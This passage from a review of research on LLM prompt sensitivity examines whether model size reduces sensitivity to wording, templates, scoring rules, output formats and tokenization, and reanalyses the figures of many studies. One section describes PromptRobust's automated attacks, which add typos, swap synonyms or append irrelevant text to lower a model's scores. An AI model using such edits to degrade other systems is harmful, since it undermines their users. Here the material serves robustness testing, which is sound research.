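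Each model may have had trouble with different wordings, or the scores may have contained a lot of random variation. Random variation would make the standard deviations overstate sensitivity to wording at every size.

The 70B model did do better in one test. Cao and colleagues showed each model the phrasings of a request on which it had performed best and worst, and asked it which would get the better answer. The 70B model was right 59% of the time, and the two smaller models about half the time.

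### Correcting for the mean win rate

The larger models may have varied more only because they won more often. The standard deviation can be at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the mean win rate, and this limit rises from 0.40 for Llama 2 7B to 0.45 for the 70B. Dividing each standard deviation by its limit roughly corrects for this. The table compares the results with those from the more common method of dividing by the mean.

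| Model | Standard deviation (points) | Divided by the mean | Divided by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.3 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 13B | 16.3 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 70B | 15.6 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 2B | 11.8 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 7B | 19.1 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

Whether the larger model is steadier depends on the measure. Llama 2 70B is less steady than Llama 2 7B by the plain standard deviation, steadier when the standard deviation is divided by the mean, and about equal when it is divided by the limit. Gemma 7B is steadier than Gemma 2B when the standard deviation is divided by the mean, but less steady by the other two measures.

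Dividing by the mean gives different results depending on whether one counts successes or failures, as with GPT-4's error rates on MMLU. Using loss rates instead of win rates gives 0.22 for Llama 2 70B and 0.17 for the 7B, which reverses their order. The limit is the same for wins and losses, so it avoids this problem.

After this correction, Cao and colleagues' data no longer suggest that larger Llama 2 models are less robust, but they don't show that larger ones are more robust either. Gemma still became less robust with size.

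The correction is rough because the published figures are averages over requests. Suppose a model wins 10% of the time on one request and 50% on another. Its mean is 30%, and the limit at 30% is 0.46, but the limits for the two requests are 0.30 and 0.50, which average 0.40. Using the overall mean therefore makes the limit too high and the corrected deviation too low, by an amount that depends on how much a model's win rate varies between requests. This error alone could explain a difference as small as the one between 0.34 and 0.38.

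### Accuracy and variation in classification tasks

*Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) tested 21 models on four classification tasks. The prompt templates combined different labels, separators and line breaks, and each model was run with ten random templates for each of three sets of solved examples. Accuracy tended to rise with size, but its standard deviation reached 35% of the mean even among the largest models, so the paper describes template sensitivity as a problem at every size.

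Its Llama 2 results are more favorable to larger models than that summary suggests. The table gives accuracy with four solved examples, plus or minus the standard deviation over the 30 runs.

| Task | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 92 ± 7 | 92 ± 9 |
| DBPedia (type of encyclopedia entry) | 51 ± 9 | 60 ± 5 |
| AG News (topic of news articles) | 76 ± 9 | 82 ± 5 |
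| TREC (type of question) | 41 ± 14 | 51 ± 6 |

On three of the four tasks, the 70B model's standard deviation was about 40% to 60% of the 13B's. The largest possible standard deviation is nearly the same at both models' mean accuracies, so the 70B's higher means do not explain the drop. But the runs differed in their solved examples as well as their templates, and the 70B may have been steadier partly because it depended less on which examples it was given.

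Falcon shows a similar pattern. On SST-2 with four examples, the standard deviation was 15 points at 1B, 16 at 7B and 7 at 40B. With only two examples, it was 16 or 17 points at all three sizes. The first version of LLaMA shows no such gain, with standard deviations on SST-2 of 10, 14, 16 and 10 points as size rises from 7B to 65B. In these tests, larger size reduced the spread in some families but not others, and the size of the reduction could depend on the number of examples.

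Averaging over templates sometimes helped more than using a larger model. Voronov and colleagues ran a model on the same question under five templates and averaged the probabilities it gave each answer. On SST-2 with two examples, this raised Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 79 ± 17 to 85 ± 9, while the 70B model with a single template scored 83 ± 14. With averaging, the 13B model was at least as accurate as the 70B model and varied less, and its five runs take roughly as much computation as one run of the 70B model. On TREC, averaging raised the 13B model's accuracy but did not reduce its variation.

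### Edits chosen to do harm

Someone may also alter a prompt deliberately to make a model fail. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests models with automated attacks that search for prompt edits that lower a model's score. Some attacks add typos, some swap words for near-synonyms, and others append irrelevant text or imitate the English of non-native speakers. The main measure is the share of its original score that a model loses, averaged over attacks and tasks.

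| Model | Size | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 0.8B | 13% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 13B | 51% |
| Vicuna-13B | 13B | 69% |
| Flan-UL2 | 20B | 8% |
| ChatGPT | undisclosed | 18% |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 8% |

The smallest model lost less performance than ChatGPT, and Zhu and colleagues found no clear correlation between size and robustness across these models. They suggest that training matters more than size, because developers had fine-tuned both Flan models on large collections of tasks.

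But the losses are hard to compare. Vicuna scored only 21% on SST-2 before any attack, although the task has two possible answers, so it must often have failed to give a valid one. Each loss is divided by the starting score, so a score this low makes every lost point count for more. GPT-4 had an easier test than the others, because Zhu and colleagues reused the edits they had found by attacking ChatGPT.

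Some edits also changed the meaning of the prompt, as when one attack turned "calculate the answer" into "calculate the address". Five people reviewed a sample of the edited prompts and accepted at least 85%, so most edits were reasonable, but some of the losses may come from instructions whose meaning had changed.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the chat versions of Llama 2 at all three sizes on SST-2 and a grammar task. In the main text, they report that larger models were typically more robust, with exceptions. In the appendix, they emphasize the exceptions and add that the smaller models sometimes scored higher under attack. Both descriptions fit a weak advantage for size within the family, which the comparison across different models would hide.

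### Later tests of the same question

Newer studies have repeated the comparison with better models and reached different conclusions about whether size helps. The broadest, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, covers 50 open models and finds that prompt sensitivity falls as size increases within a model family.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) finds that spread did not decline with size among ten instruction-tuned models of 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters. On SST-2, Qwen-2.5-3B had a spread of 3 points, Llama-3.2-1B had 20, and a 7B Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had 92. But the study included only one or two models per family, so differences in training could easily have hidden an effect of size.

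*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. The variation in accuracy across formats fell from 7.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL 7B to 2.6 for the 32B version, but for Gemma 3 it rose from 3.9 points in a smaller model to 5.9 in the 27B version. In Voronov and colleagues' data, too, size helped some model families and not others.

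*Promptception* (2025) found that a 1B model was highly sensitive to wording, while 8B and 38B models were about as sensitive as each other. If most of the benefit of size comes below about 8B parameters, a comparison of Llama 2 models, which start at 7B, would miss it. However, Qwen2.5-VL improved between 7B and 32B, so this threshold does not hold for every model family.

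## How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring method

Most of the Llama 2 experiments scored answers with a fixed rule, either reading the probabilities of the options or matching text. Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from such rules rather than the models. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. Where they used a fixed rule, they compared it with an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether an answer means the same as the correct one.

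Four of the models were open and had 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral. The other three were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also served as the judge.

### How a right answer loses marks

NarrativeQA, one of the six benchmarks, consists of questions about stories. Its fixed scoring rule counts the words that a response shares with the reference answer. Suppose the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". Half the words in each appear in the other, so the score is 0.5 out of 1. Under another template the model might write "50 years" and score 1, even though its answer means the same thing.

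Some fixed rules don't have this problem. The rule for MATH, a set of competition problems, extracts the final expression, simplifies it and checks whether it is mathematically equivalent to the reference answer. Its scores were about as stable across templates as the judge's.

### Scores under the two methods

For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues used log-likelihood scoring as the fixed rule, and only for the four open models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

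The paper gives the range under the judge as 0.17, or 17 points, which is impossible with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. For a given range, the standard deviation is smallest when the other ten scores lie exactly halfway between the best and the worst, and it then equals the range divided by √24, or about 4.9. A standard deviation of 0.5 points therefore allows a range of at most about 2.5 points. The figure is probably a misprint for 0.017, or 1.7 points.

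Hua and colleagues also checked whether the models rank in the same order under different templates. They averaged Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs of templates. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
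| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The middle two columns are the fair comparison, since adding the commercial models raises the correlation partly because they are easy to tell apart from the open ones. On ARC-Challenge, the commercial models scored 94% to 96%, while the open models scored 83% to 90%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the order of the four open models still varied a good deal when the judge scored the answers.

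When Hua and colleagues regraded the chat version of Llama 2 7B in an appendix, the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and its mean accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. Some of Llama 2's reputation for sensitivity may therefore come from log-likelihood scoring. The scoring method can't explain all of it, because Cao and colleagues used a judge and still found a 45-point gap for Llama 2 70B. Sclar and colleagues tested base models, which Hua and colleagues did not regrade.

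### Why log-likelihood scoring can fail

Log-likelihood scoring avoids the "Fifty years" problem because it doesn't use a written answer, but Gemma 2's scores suggest that it can fail in another way. Scores between 25% and 90% can have a standard deviation of at most about 33 points, which requires half of them to be at each end. Gemma 2's standard deviation was 28, so most of its scores were near one end or the other. With four options, guessing would give 25%, so under some templates the method apparently got almost no information from a model that could answer 90% of the questions in writing.

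One likely reason is that several templates require a set phrase. If the required reply is "I have chosen option [choice]", the most likely first token is "I", and the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that point may be a poor guide to which option the model would go on to choose.

Log-likelihood scoring often produces low scores. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared it with written answers across 36 open models. Average accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 46% with log-likelihood scoring and 76% when the models could reason before giving a final answer. Accuracy was still 74% when they had to give only the final answer, so reasoning accounts for little of the gap.

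The probabilities also depend heavily on the template. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tested models of up to 4 billion parameters with 12 equivalent templates. The template typically had more influence than the question on the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If all four options become less likely by the same factor, the same option still wins, but the result can change if some options drop more than others.

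### What remains after regrading

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The table shows how often the grade was the same every time.

| Benchmark | Model | Same grade under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 | 52% |
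| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |

Hua and colleagues read these figures generously when they conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. On nearly half the GPQA questions, at least one template changed whether Gemma 2 was right, and this time people had read the answers. The MATH figure is harder to interpret because the solved examples in the prompt changed along with the template.

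Gemma 2's ARC score can stay stable across templates, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, even though its grades change on 14% of the questions. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions, so 14% is about 164. If the model got each of those right half the time, independently under each template, the number of right answers would have a standard deviation of √(164 × ¼), or about 6.4. That is about 0.5% of the test, which matches the observed figure.

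Tests from 2026 also find sensitivity in models asked only for an answer letter, which leaves a grader little to misread.

### How far to trust the judge

The judge agreed closely with the students. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.92 over all six benchmarks. It was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, where the students also agreed least with each other.

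Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge changed little except the scores for Gemini's own answers. Those scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when Gemini was the judge and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini was. So most of Gemini's apparent sensitivity on this benchmark in the main results seems to come from the judge.

Language models are less dependable in other grading roles. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, found that models used to extract the chosen option from a response make systematic errors. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), models chose the better of two responses under two equivalent wordings of the instructions. GPT-4o-mini gave the same preference under both wordings on only 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 7. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing the better response is harder than comparing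 an answer with a reference. But Cao and colleagues' win rates for Llama 2 depend on this harder kind of judgment, so some of the variation they found may come from their judge.

### Right labels in broken JSON

Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured the models' choice of answer separately from the form of their replies. They asked eight open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to label 4,000 news articles as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. The reply had to be a JSON object with the label, a short supporting quotation and a list of three telling phrases from the article. Each model answered a base prompt and three paraphrases with the same requirements, three times each at a temperature of 0.2.

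To compare labels, Maiti and Chowdhury accepted any response in which they could identify the category, even if the JSON was broken. The table compares each paraphrase with the base prompt for four of the models.

| Model | Same label, paraphrases 1 / 2 / 3 | Readable JSON under both prompts, paraphrases 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 92% / 93% / 91% | 95% / 96% / 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% / 95% / 95% | 31% / 98% / 30% |
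| Llama-3-8B | 83% / 92% / 94% | 15% / 27% / 92% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20% / 30% / 35% | 18% / 35% / 4% |

The remaining four models resembled Mistral. For Qwen2.5, two of the paraphrases left the label almost unchanged but made the JSON unreadable in about 70% of cases. Random sampling can't explain this, since Qwen2.5 produced readable JSON in all three runs of the base prompt for 98% of the articles.

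In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly labeled an article about golf's Ryder Cup as Sports under both prompts, but under the first paraphrase it left out the square brackets around the list of phrases, which made the JSON invalid. A grader that reads only valid JSON would mark the answer wrong. A program that needed the JSON could not use the answer, and for its user the failure would be as real as GPT-4's failure to write code when the prompt was in JSON.

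Olmo-3's choices may be steadier than the table suggests, although it appears unstable in both respects. When it answered the base prompt three times, it produced JSON every time for 34.7% of the articles and a stable label for 34.0%. This suggests its labels rarely changed when it gave a readable answer, and many mismatches come from responses with no identifiable label.

Measured compliance also depends on how strict the rule is. Under the base prompt, 99% of Qwen2.5's responses contained readable JSON, 50% met all the requirements for the three fields, and 14% consisted of JSON and nothing else. Maiti and Chowdhury's combined measure, execution agreement, is harder to use because the 16% they report for Qwen2.5 on the first paraphrase doesn't fit their definition. The definition requires both responses to be fully valid, but only 0.7% of the responses to that paraphrase were.

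### What strict scoring does to comparisons of size

A model that follows output instructions better will look more robust under strict scoring, even if it is no more consistent at choosing the right answer. Suppose a small and a large model both choose the right option on 80% of questions, whether the prompt is in plain text or JSON. The small model puts its answer in the required form 95% of the time with plain text and 60% with JSON, while the large one does so 99% and 97% of the time. If formatting errors are equally common on right and wrong choices, a strict grader gives the small model 76% and 48%, a spread of 28 points, and the large model 79% and 78%.

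Hua and colleagues can't say how much of the reported advantage of larger models comes from the scoring method. They didn't compare different sizes of model within any family, and the sizes of the three commercial models they tested are undisclosed.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did include such families. They asked 36 open models, from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, to end each response with "Final answer:" and the answer. They graded the responses with both a strict text-matching rule and a judge that agreed with people on 97.5% of 3,212 grades. Larger models usually followed the instruction more often. On CoQA, a reading test, the rule found no answer in 31% of responses from Llama 3 1B, 6% from the 8B model and none from the 70B. But there were large exceptions. On MATH, the rule found no answer in 92% of responses from the 70B model and 18% from the 8B.

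The accuracy lost to strict scoring did not fall steadily as models got larger. The table shows the difference between the two grades on multiple-choice questions.

| Family | Sizes | Strict score minus judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B | −0.9, −13.1, −23.3, −1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | −20.8, −3.2, −7.0, −19.3, −23.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | −0.1, +0.3, −0.1, +0.1 |

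Qwen 3 32B nearly always wrote the required line, but the text after it often didn't match the expected text. Similarly, on a MATH problem, Falcon 3 7B gave the correct answer, 45, but the rule marked it wrong because the model put a typeset box around the number. Strict scoring would make Llama 3 70B look much better than it is compared with Llama 3 8B, and Qwen 3 32B look much worse than it is compared with Qwen 3 4B. These tests used only one output instruction, so they measure how much accuracy strict scoring hides, but not how much a score changes between prompt formats.

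Training can matter more than size for producing the required format. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), 65% of a 9B Qwen model's outputs broke the required format on one task, compared with 42% for a 122B version and none for the 31B Gemma 4. *VAREX* (2026) tested how well models copy information from documents into a JSON structure. Some models below 4B repeated the empty structure instead of filling it in. They did this in 2% to 3% of cases when the prompt described the structure simply, and in 68% to 69% when the description used reusable definitions. NuExtract 2.0, a 2B model trained specifically for extraction and tested with its own prompt format, never made this error.

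## Fifty open models compared, and what size changes inside them

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, the study of 50 open models mentioned earlier, provides the broadest evidence that size helps within a model family. Qin, Wang and colleagues also examined how each model arrives at its answer. They used the probability of the right answer letter, as log-likelihood scoring does, so some of the instability they measured might not appear in a written answer.

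Qin and colleagues put multiple-choice questions from ARC and MMLU into five templates that differ only in small details, such as "ANSWERS:" instead of "Answers:", a double colon, or "A)" instead of "A." The main results therefore concern small edits, like those Sclar and colleagues studied, and don't show the effect of changing a prompt from plain text to JSON.

### Splitting a score into contributions

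The method starts with a score for the right answer, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of everything else. The score is 0 when the right answer has a probability of 50%, and about 2.2 when it has 90%. The method then works out which words produce that score:

1. Hide some words of the question and its options by replacing each with a placeholder token, and record the score. The words of the template stay visible.
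2. Repeat this for every combination of hidden and visible words.
3. For each set of words, calculate how much of the score appears only when all of them are visible. This is the set's contribution, which the paper calls an interaction.
4. Do the same with a second template, and compare each set's contributions under the two.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the score is −1.0 with both "lay" and "eggs" hidden, −0.8 with only "lay" visible, −0.5 with only "eggs" visible, and 0.6 with both visible. "Lay" adds 0.2 on its own and "eggs" adds 0.5. These would raise the score to −0.3, so the other 0.9 comes from the two words appearing together.

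For larger sets, the calculation subtracts the contributions of all the smaller sets inside them. The contribution of a set *S* is

*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) *v*(*T*),

where the sum runs over every subset *T* of *S*, and *v*(*T*) is the score when only the words in *T* are visible. The full method also finds sets in which any one word is enough, such as "terrible" and "awful" in a bad review. A question with 13 words has 2^13, or 8,192, combinations to test under each template, so the method is practical only for short texts unless the tester leaves out some words or merges them into phrases.

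Qin and colleagues rescale the contributions to lie between −1 and 1, and keep those above 0.1 or below −0.1 under at least one template. For each set, they then divide the difference between its two contributions by the average of their absolute values. Their example is the question "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs", with the options chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles. The model changed its answer from dogs to chickens when "Answers" became "ANSWERS".

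| Set of words | "Answers" | "ANSWERS" | Difference | Average size | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lay, eggs | 0.624 | 0.608 | 0.017 | 0.616 | 0.03 |
| NOT, lay, eggs, dogs | 0.518 | −0.059 | 0.577 | 0.288 | 2.00 |

The contribution of "lay, eggs" hardly changed, but the set that connects "NOT" with the right answer went from supporting that answer to slightly opposing it.

A model's sensitivity score is the average relative change over all sets, pairs of templates and questions. It runs from 0 to 2. Any change in a contribution's sign counts as 2, so a move from 0.11 to −0.01 raises the average as much as a move from 0.9 to −0.9. If the signs under two templates were unrelated, and positive and negative contributions were equally common, half the sets would score 2 and the average would be at least 1.

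### Sensitivity within each family

The table shows the ARC scores of the six model series that Qin and colleagues used to study size. All except the first are instruction-tuned. OLMo is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Series | Sizes | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 7B, 13B, 70B | 1.72, 1.63, 1.51 |
| Llama 2 chat | 7B, 13B, 70B | 1.69, 1.54, 1.43 |
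| Qwen 2 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 72B | 1.67, 1.48, 1.37, 1.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 1.68, 1.68, 1.61, 1.57, 1.45, 1.43, 1.27 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 1.67, 1.64, 1.48, 1.50, 1.43, 1.41 |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 1.74, 1.63, 1.63, 1.62 |

Before rounding, the score fell in 19 of the 21 steps from one size to the next. This pattern is much more regular than the earlier results for Llama 2, where size brought little gain. The two findings are compatible because even Llama 2 70B has a high score.

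Two generations of OLMo are exceptions. OLMo 2 improved very little above 7B. The sensitivity of the first generation, which Qin and colleagues tested but left out of their size comparison, rose from 1.63 at 1B to 1.70 at 7B.

No family was the most robust overall, and models of about the same size differed widely. Among tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, scores range from 1.37 for Qwen 2 to 1.69 for Llama 2. That gap of 0.32 is larger than the 0.26 gap between the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 chat. Qwen 2 7B was the third most robust of all 50 models, behind two models ten times its size, while the newer Qwen 2.5 7B scored 1.57. A developer who chooses a model by size or release date alone could easily end up with a more sensitive one.

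### Tuning, architecture and examples

Instruction tuning lowered the score in 14 of 15 pairs of base and tuned models, and the average change across all 15 was a drop of about 0.09. Qin and colleagues suggest that tuned models have learned what a template is for and so respond mainly to the question. Tuning and other improvements can outweigh a large difference in size. The tuned Llama 3 8B scored 1.47, slightly lower than the base Llama 2 70B at 1.51.

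Architecture also mattered. A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. It therefore has two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for a given token. The table compares mixture-of-experts models with dense models that have a similar number of active parameters.

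| Mixture-of-experts model | Active parameters | Score on ARC | Dense model | Score on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 MoE, tuned | 2.7B | 1.67 | Qwen 2.5 3B, tuned | 1.61 |
| OLMoE, base | 1B | 1.71 | OLMo 1B, base | 1.63 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B, base | 3B | 1.64 | Qwen 3 4B, base | 1.57 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B, tuned | 3B | 1.58 | Qwen 3 4B, tuned | 1.48 |

In every pair, the mixture-of-experts model was more sensitive to prompt format than the dense model, possibly because changing the template can send the same question to different experts. Qwen 3 30B-A3B, with about 30 billion total parameters, was more sensitive than a dense model with 4 billion, so total size is a poor guide to sensitivity when comparing different architectures.

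Some of these pairs are weak evidence. The first compares two generations of Qwen. The OLMo result depends on using the 1B model, which is unusually steady; the dense OLMo 7B scored 1.70, almost the same as OLMoE. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion active parameters, was less sensitive than the dense Mistral 7B before tuning and equally sensitive after it. Qin and colleagues attribute this exception to Mixtral's larger number of active parameters.

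Few-shot examples reduced sensitivity in every model tested, and for most models the first example helped most. This test used only the two templates that had differed most without examples. The prompts with examples also included an instruction, absent from the original templates, to pick the best answer and give only its letter. That instruction may account for part of the improvement from the first example.

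Qin and colleagues repeated their tests on open-ended requests, mainly with Llama 2, and then on paraphrased and reordered versions of those requests, and found the same four effects. The paraphrase results are harder to interpret because a paraphrase replaces some of the words whose contributions the method compares. For example, one request for characters who are "bald or balding" became a request for those "losing their hair or bald".

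### Why contributions from few words become steadier

Larger models were more stable mainly in the contributions of small sets of words. Qin and colleagues divided the sets into three groups: those with up to a third of the words in the question and options, those with up to two thirds, and those with more. The smallest sets were already the most stable, and increasing model size made them more so. Model size helped the middle group less and hardly changed the largest sets. Tuning, dense architecture and few-shot examples had the same pattern of effects.

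A set of four words counts as small here because the egg question has 13 words, including its options. The small sets therefore include the unstable "NOT, lay, eggs, dogs".

The results may mean that larger models become more reliable at recognizing simple combinations of words but no better at complex ones. The arithmetic could also produce a similar pattern, because the contribution of two words combines 4 scores, while that of nine words combines 512. If a new template shifted every score by a small, independent random amount, the typical error would grow with the square root of the number of scores and be about 11 times as large for nine words as for two. Real shifts are not independent, so the factor may be quite different, but the contributions of large sets should still be somewhat less stable.

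This could also hide an improvement. Relative change cannot exceed 2, so if the contributions of large sets are already close to random, a moderate reduction in the underlying shifts would barely lower their scores. The same reduction would be easy to see in small sets.

### What the decomposition proves

The contributions add up exactly to the model's score for every combination of hidden words. Qin and colleagues treat this as a guarantee that the method is faithful to the model's reasoning, but any function can be split this way, even a list of 8,192 random numbers. The theorem shows that the method loses no information about the scores, but not that the model computes its answer by adding up these contributions.

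A stronger result concerns how many contributions matter. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that a small number of them can approximate the score under three conditions:

- Sets above a certain size contribute nothing.
- The model becomes more confident, on average, as more of the input is visible.
- Its confidence does not fall too sharply when parts of the input are hidden.

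Qin and colleagues checked the result in practice and found that the largest 3% to 5% of contributions reproduced a model's scores with little error, which supports the method as a compact description. But the first condition fits poorly with their finding that large sets are the least stable. If large sets contribute almost nothing, some that pass the 0.1 cutoff may be leftovers from the calculation rather than patterns the model uses.

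The placeholder token is another weakness. Qin and colleagues replaced words with each model's token for unknown words, or with a padding token if the model had none, and they say this hides a word without giving the model an unnatural input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) disputes this for padding, because models that generate text one token at a time never learn to treat padding as missing information. A model's score on a question full of such tokens may have little to do with how it handles normal text.

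The placeholder also differs between models in the same family. Qwen 3 8B and 14B had an image-padding token, while the other dense Qwen 3 models had an end-of-text token. Qwen 3's only rise in sensitivity, between 4B and 8B, coincides with this change. The largest effect of tuning, a fall of 0.21 for Qwen 2 7B, also involves two different placeholders. Qwen 2.5 had the same placeholder at every size, and its sensitivity fell the most of any series, so the effect of size does not depend on this problem.

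### Changes behind unchanged answers

When two templates led to different answers, about half of the contributions changed sign, roughly as many as would if the signs were unrelated. Only 3% to 7% kept their sign and approximate size. The rest kept their sign but more than doubled or shrank by more than half.

In the individual cases that Qin and colleagues examined, 60% to 80% of contributions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. An answer depends on their sum, so large changes can cancel out. For example, 1.0 and −0.4 have the same sum as 0.2 and 0.4.

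Other work has found similar hidden changes, but a different effect of model size. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, altered the images given to models that answer questions about images. The models often gave the same answers even though their internal representations, the lists of numbers that encode the input, changed substantially. Larger models were more accurate, but their representations changed as much as those of smaller models, or more.

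This conflict may come partly from the measure used. Qin and colleagues also compared representations directly, using two standard distance measures. Instruction tuning made models steadier in 7 of 15 pairs by one measure and in 9 by the other, compared with 14 by their own sensitivity score. They present this as a reason to prefer their score, but this assumes that tuned models really are steadier. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of perturbation on small GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 models, and they warn against judging robustness by any single measure.

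Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, found that the direction of an internal change matters as well as its size, so a large change does not necessarily mean that an answer is about to flip. They took 27 cases in which rewording a question had made Qwen 3 32B answer wrongly, and adjusted the output of one component inside the model. Moving that output toward its value for the original wording restored the right answer in 13 cases. Random adjustments of the same size never did so in 108 attempts.

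The failures also depended on the order of the answer options. When Hu and colleagues tried four orders, 28 of 32 harmful rewordings caused an error in only one, and none did in all four. The model's confidence in its original answer also helped predict whether it would fail, which suggests that changes in confidence might be another way larger models become steadier.

Two other studies give different accounts of what happens inside a model. Liu and Chu found that in small models the representations of equivalent prompts start close together and move apart from layer to layer. Removing the difference at a chosen layer made the outputs more alike, though this is partly expected because the later layers then receive more similar inputs. By contrast, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that written instructions and worked examples of the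 same task activated some of the same components, and that differences in how strongly they did so helped explain differences in performance. The contribution of each component could therefore change a great deal between prompts even if a model uses many of the same components for both.

### The same text in different tokens

Another test of size changes how the prompt is split into tokens but not its text. A program called a tokenizer divides text into tokens in one standard way, but the model's vocabulary usually allows others. The word "time" might normally be one token, but it could also be "ti" and "me", or four single letters. Models rarely see these splits in training, though these splits can arise when developers modify a tokenizer afterward.

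*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested such random divisions in 27 languages. The table gives the normal accuracy of three Qwen 3 models, then the share of that accuracy they lost when the text was divided randomly.

| Test | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (math problems) | 44.3, lost 21.1% | 45.9, lost 19.9% | 45.3, lost 16.2% |
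| MLQA (finding answers in a passage) | 47.6, lost 14.6% | 58.1, lost 12.0% | 65.3, lost 10.8% |
| Global-MMLU-Lite (multiple choice) | unusable | 59.9, lost 9.0% | 58.1, lost 7.5% |
| Multi-ARC (multiple choice) | unusable | 78.3, lost 8.5% | 78.4, lost 7.2% |

The multiple-choice results for the 4B model are unusable because it often failed to follow the instruction to reply with only a letter. Its accuracy even appeared to rise by more than a quarter when the tokens changed.

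Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that robustness improves with size, with diminishing returns after 8B. Only the MLQA results show those diminishing returns. On MGSM, the larger improvement came between 8B and 14B.

MLQA is also the weakest evidence of improvement. Models of all three sizes lost about 7 accuracy points on it, and the percentage loss fell only because the larger models started from higher scores. On the other three tests, accuracy was nearly the same at 8B and 14B, but the loss shrank by about one or two points. Higher accuracy cannot explain those reductions, so they are better evidence that size itself helped.

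The differences between families were larger. Averaged over six tests, Llama 3.1 8B lost 24% of its accuracy and Qwen 3 8B lost 11%. That gap is much wider than the one between Qwen 3 4B and 14B on either of the two tests where both gave usable results.

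## How confidence and training make answers harder to flip

A larger model's answers could be harder to flip for two reasons. The gap in probability between its chosen answer and the alternatives may be wider, or a change of prompt may shift those probabilities less. Training can affect both, even when model size stays the same.

### A simple model of a flipped answer

The margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the runner-up's. If a model gives B a probability of 62% and C 38%, its margin is about 0.5. At 88% and 12%, the margin is about 2.

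Suppose a new format shifts the margin by a normally distributed amount with mean zero. The answer flips when the shift pushes the margin below zero. The table shows how often that happens.

| Margin | Standard deviation of the shift | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 31% |
| 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 16% |

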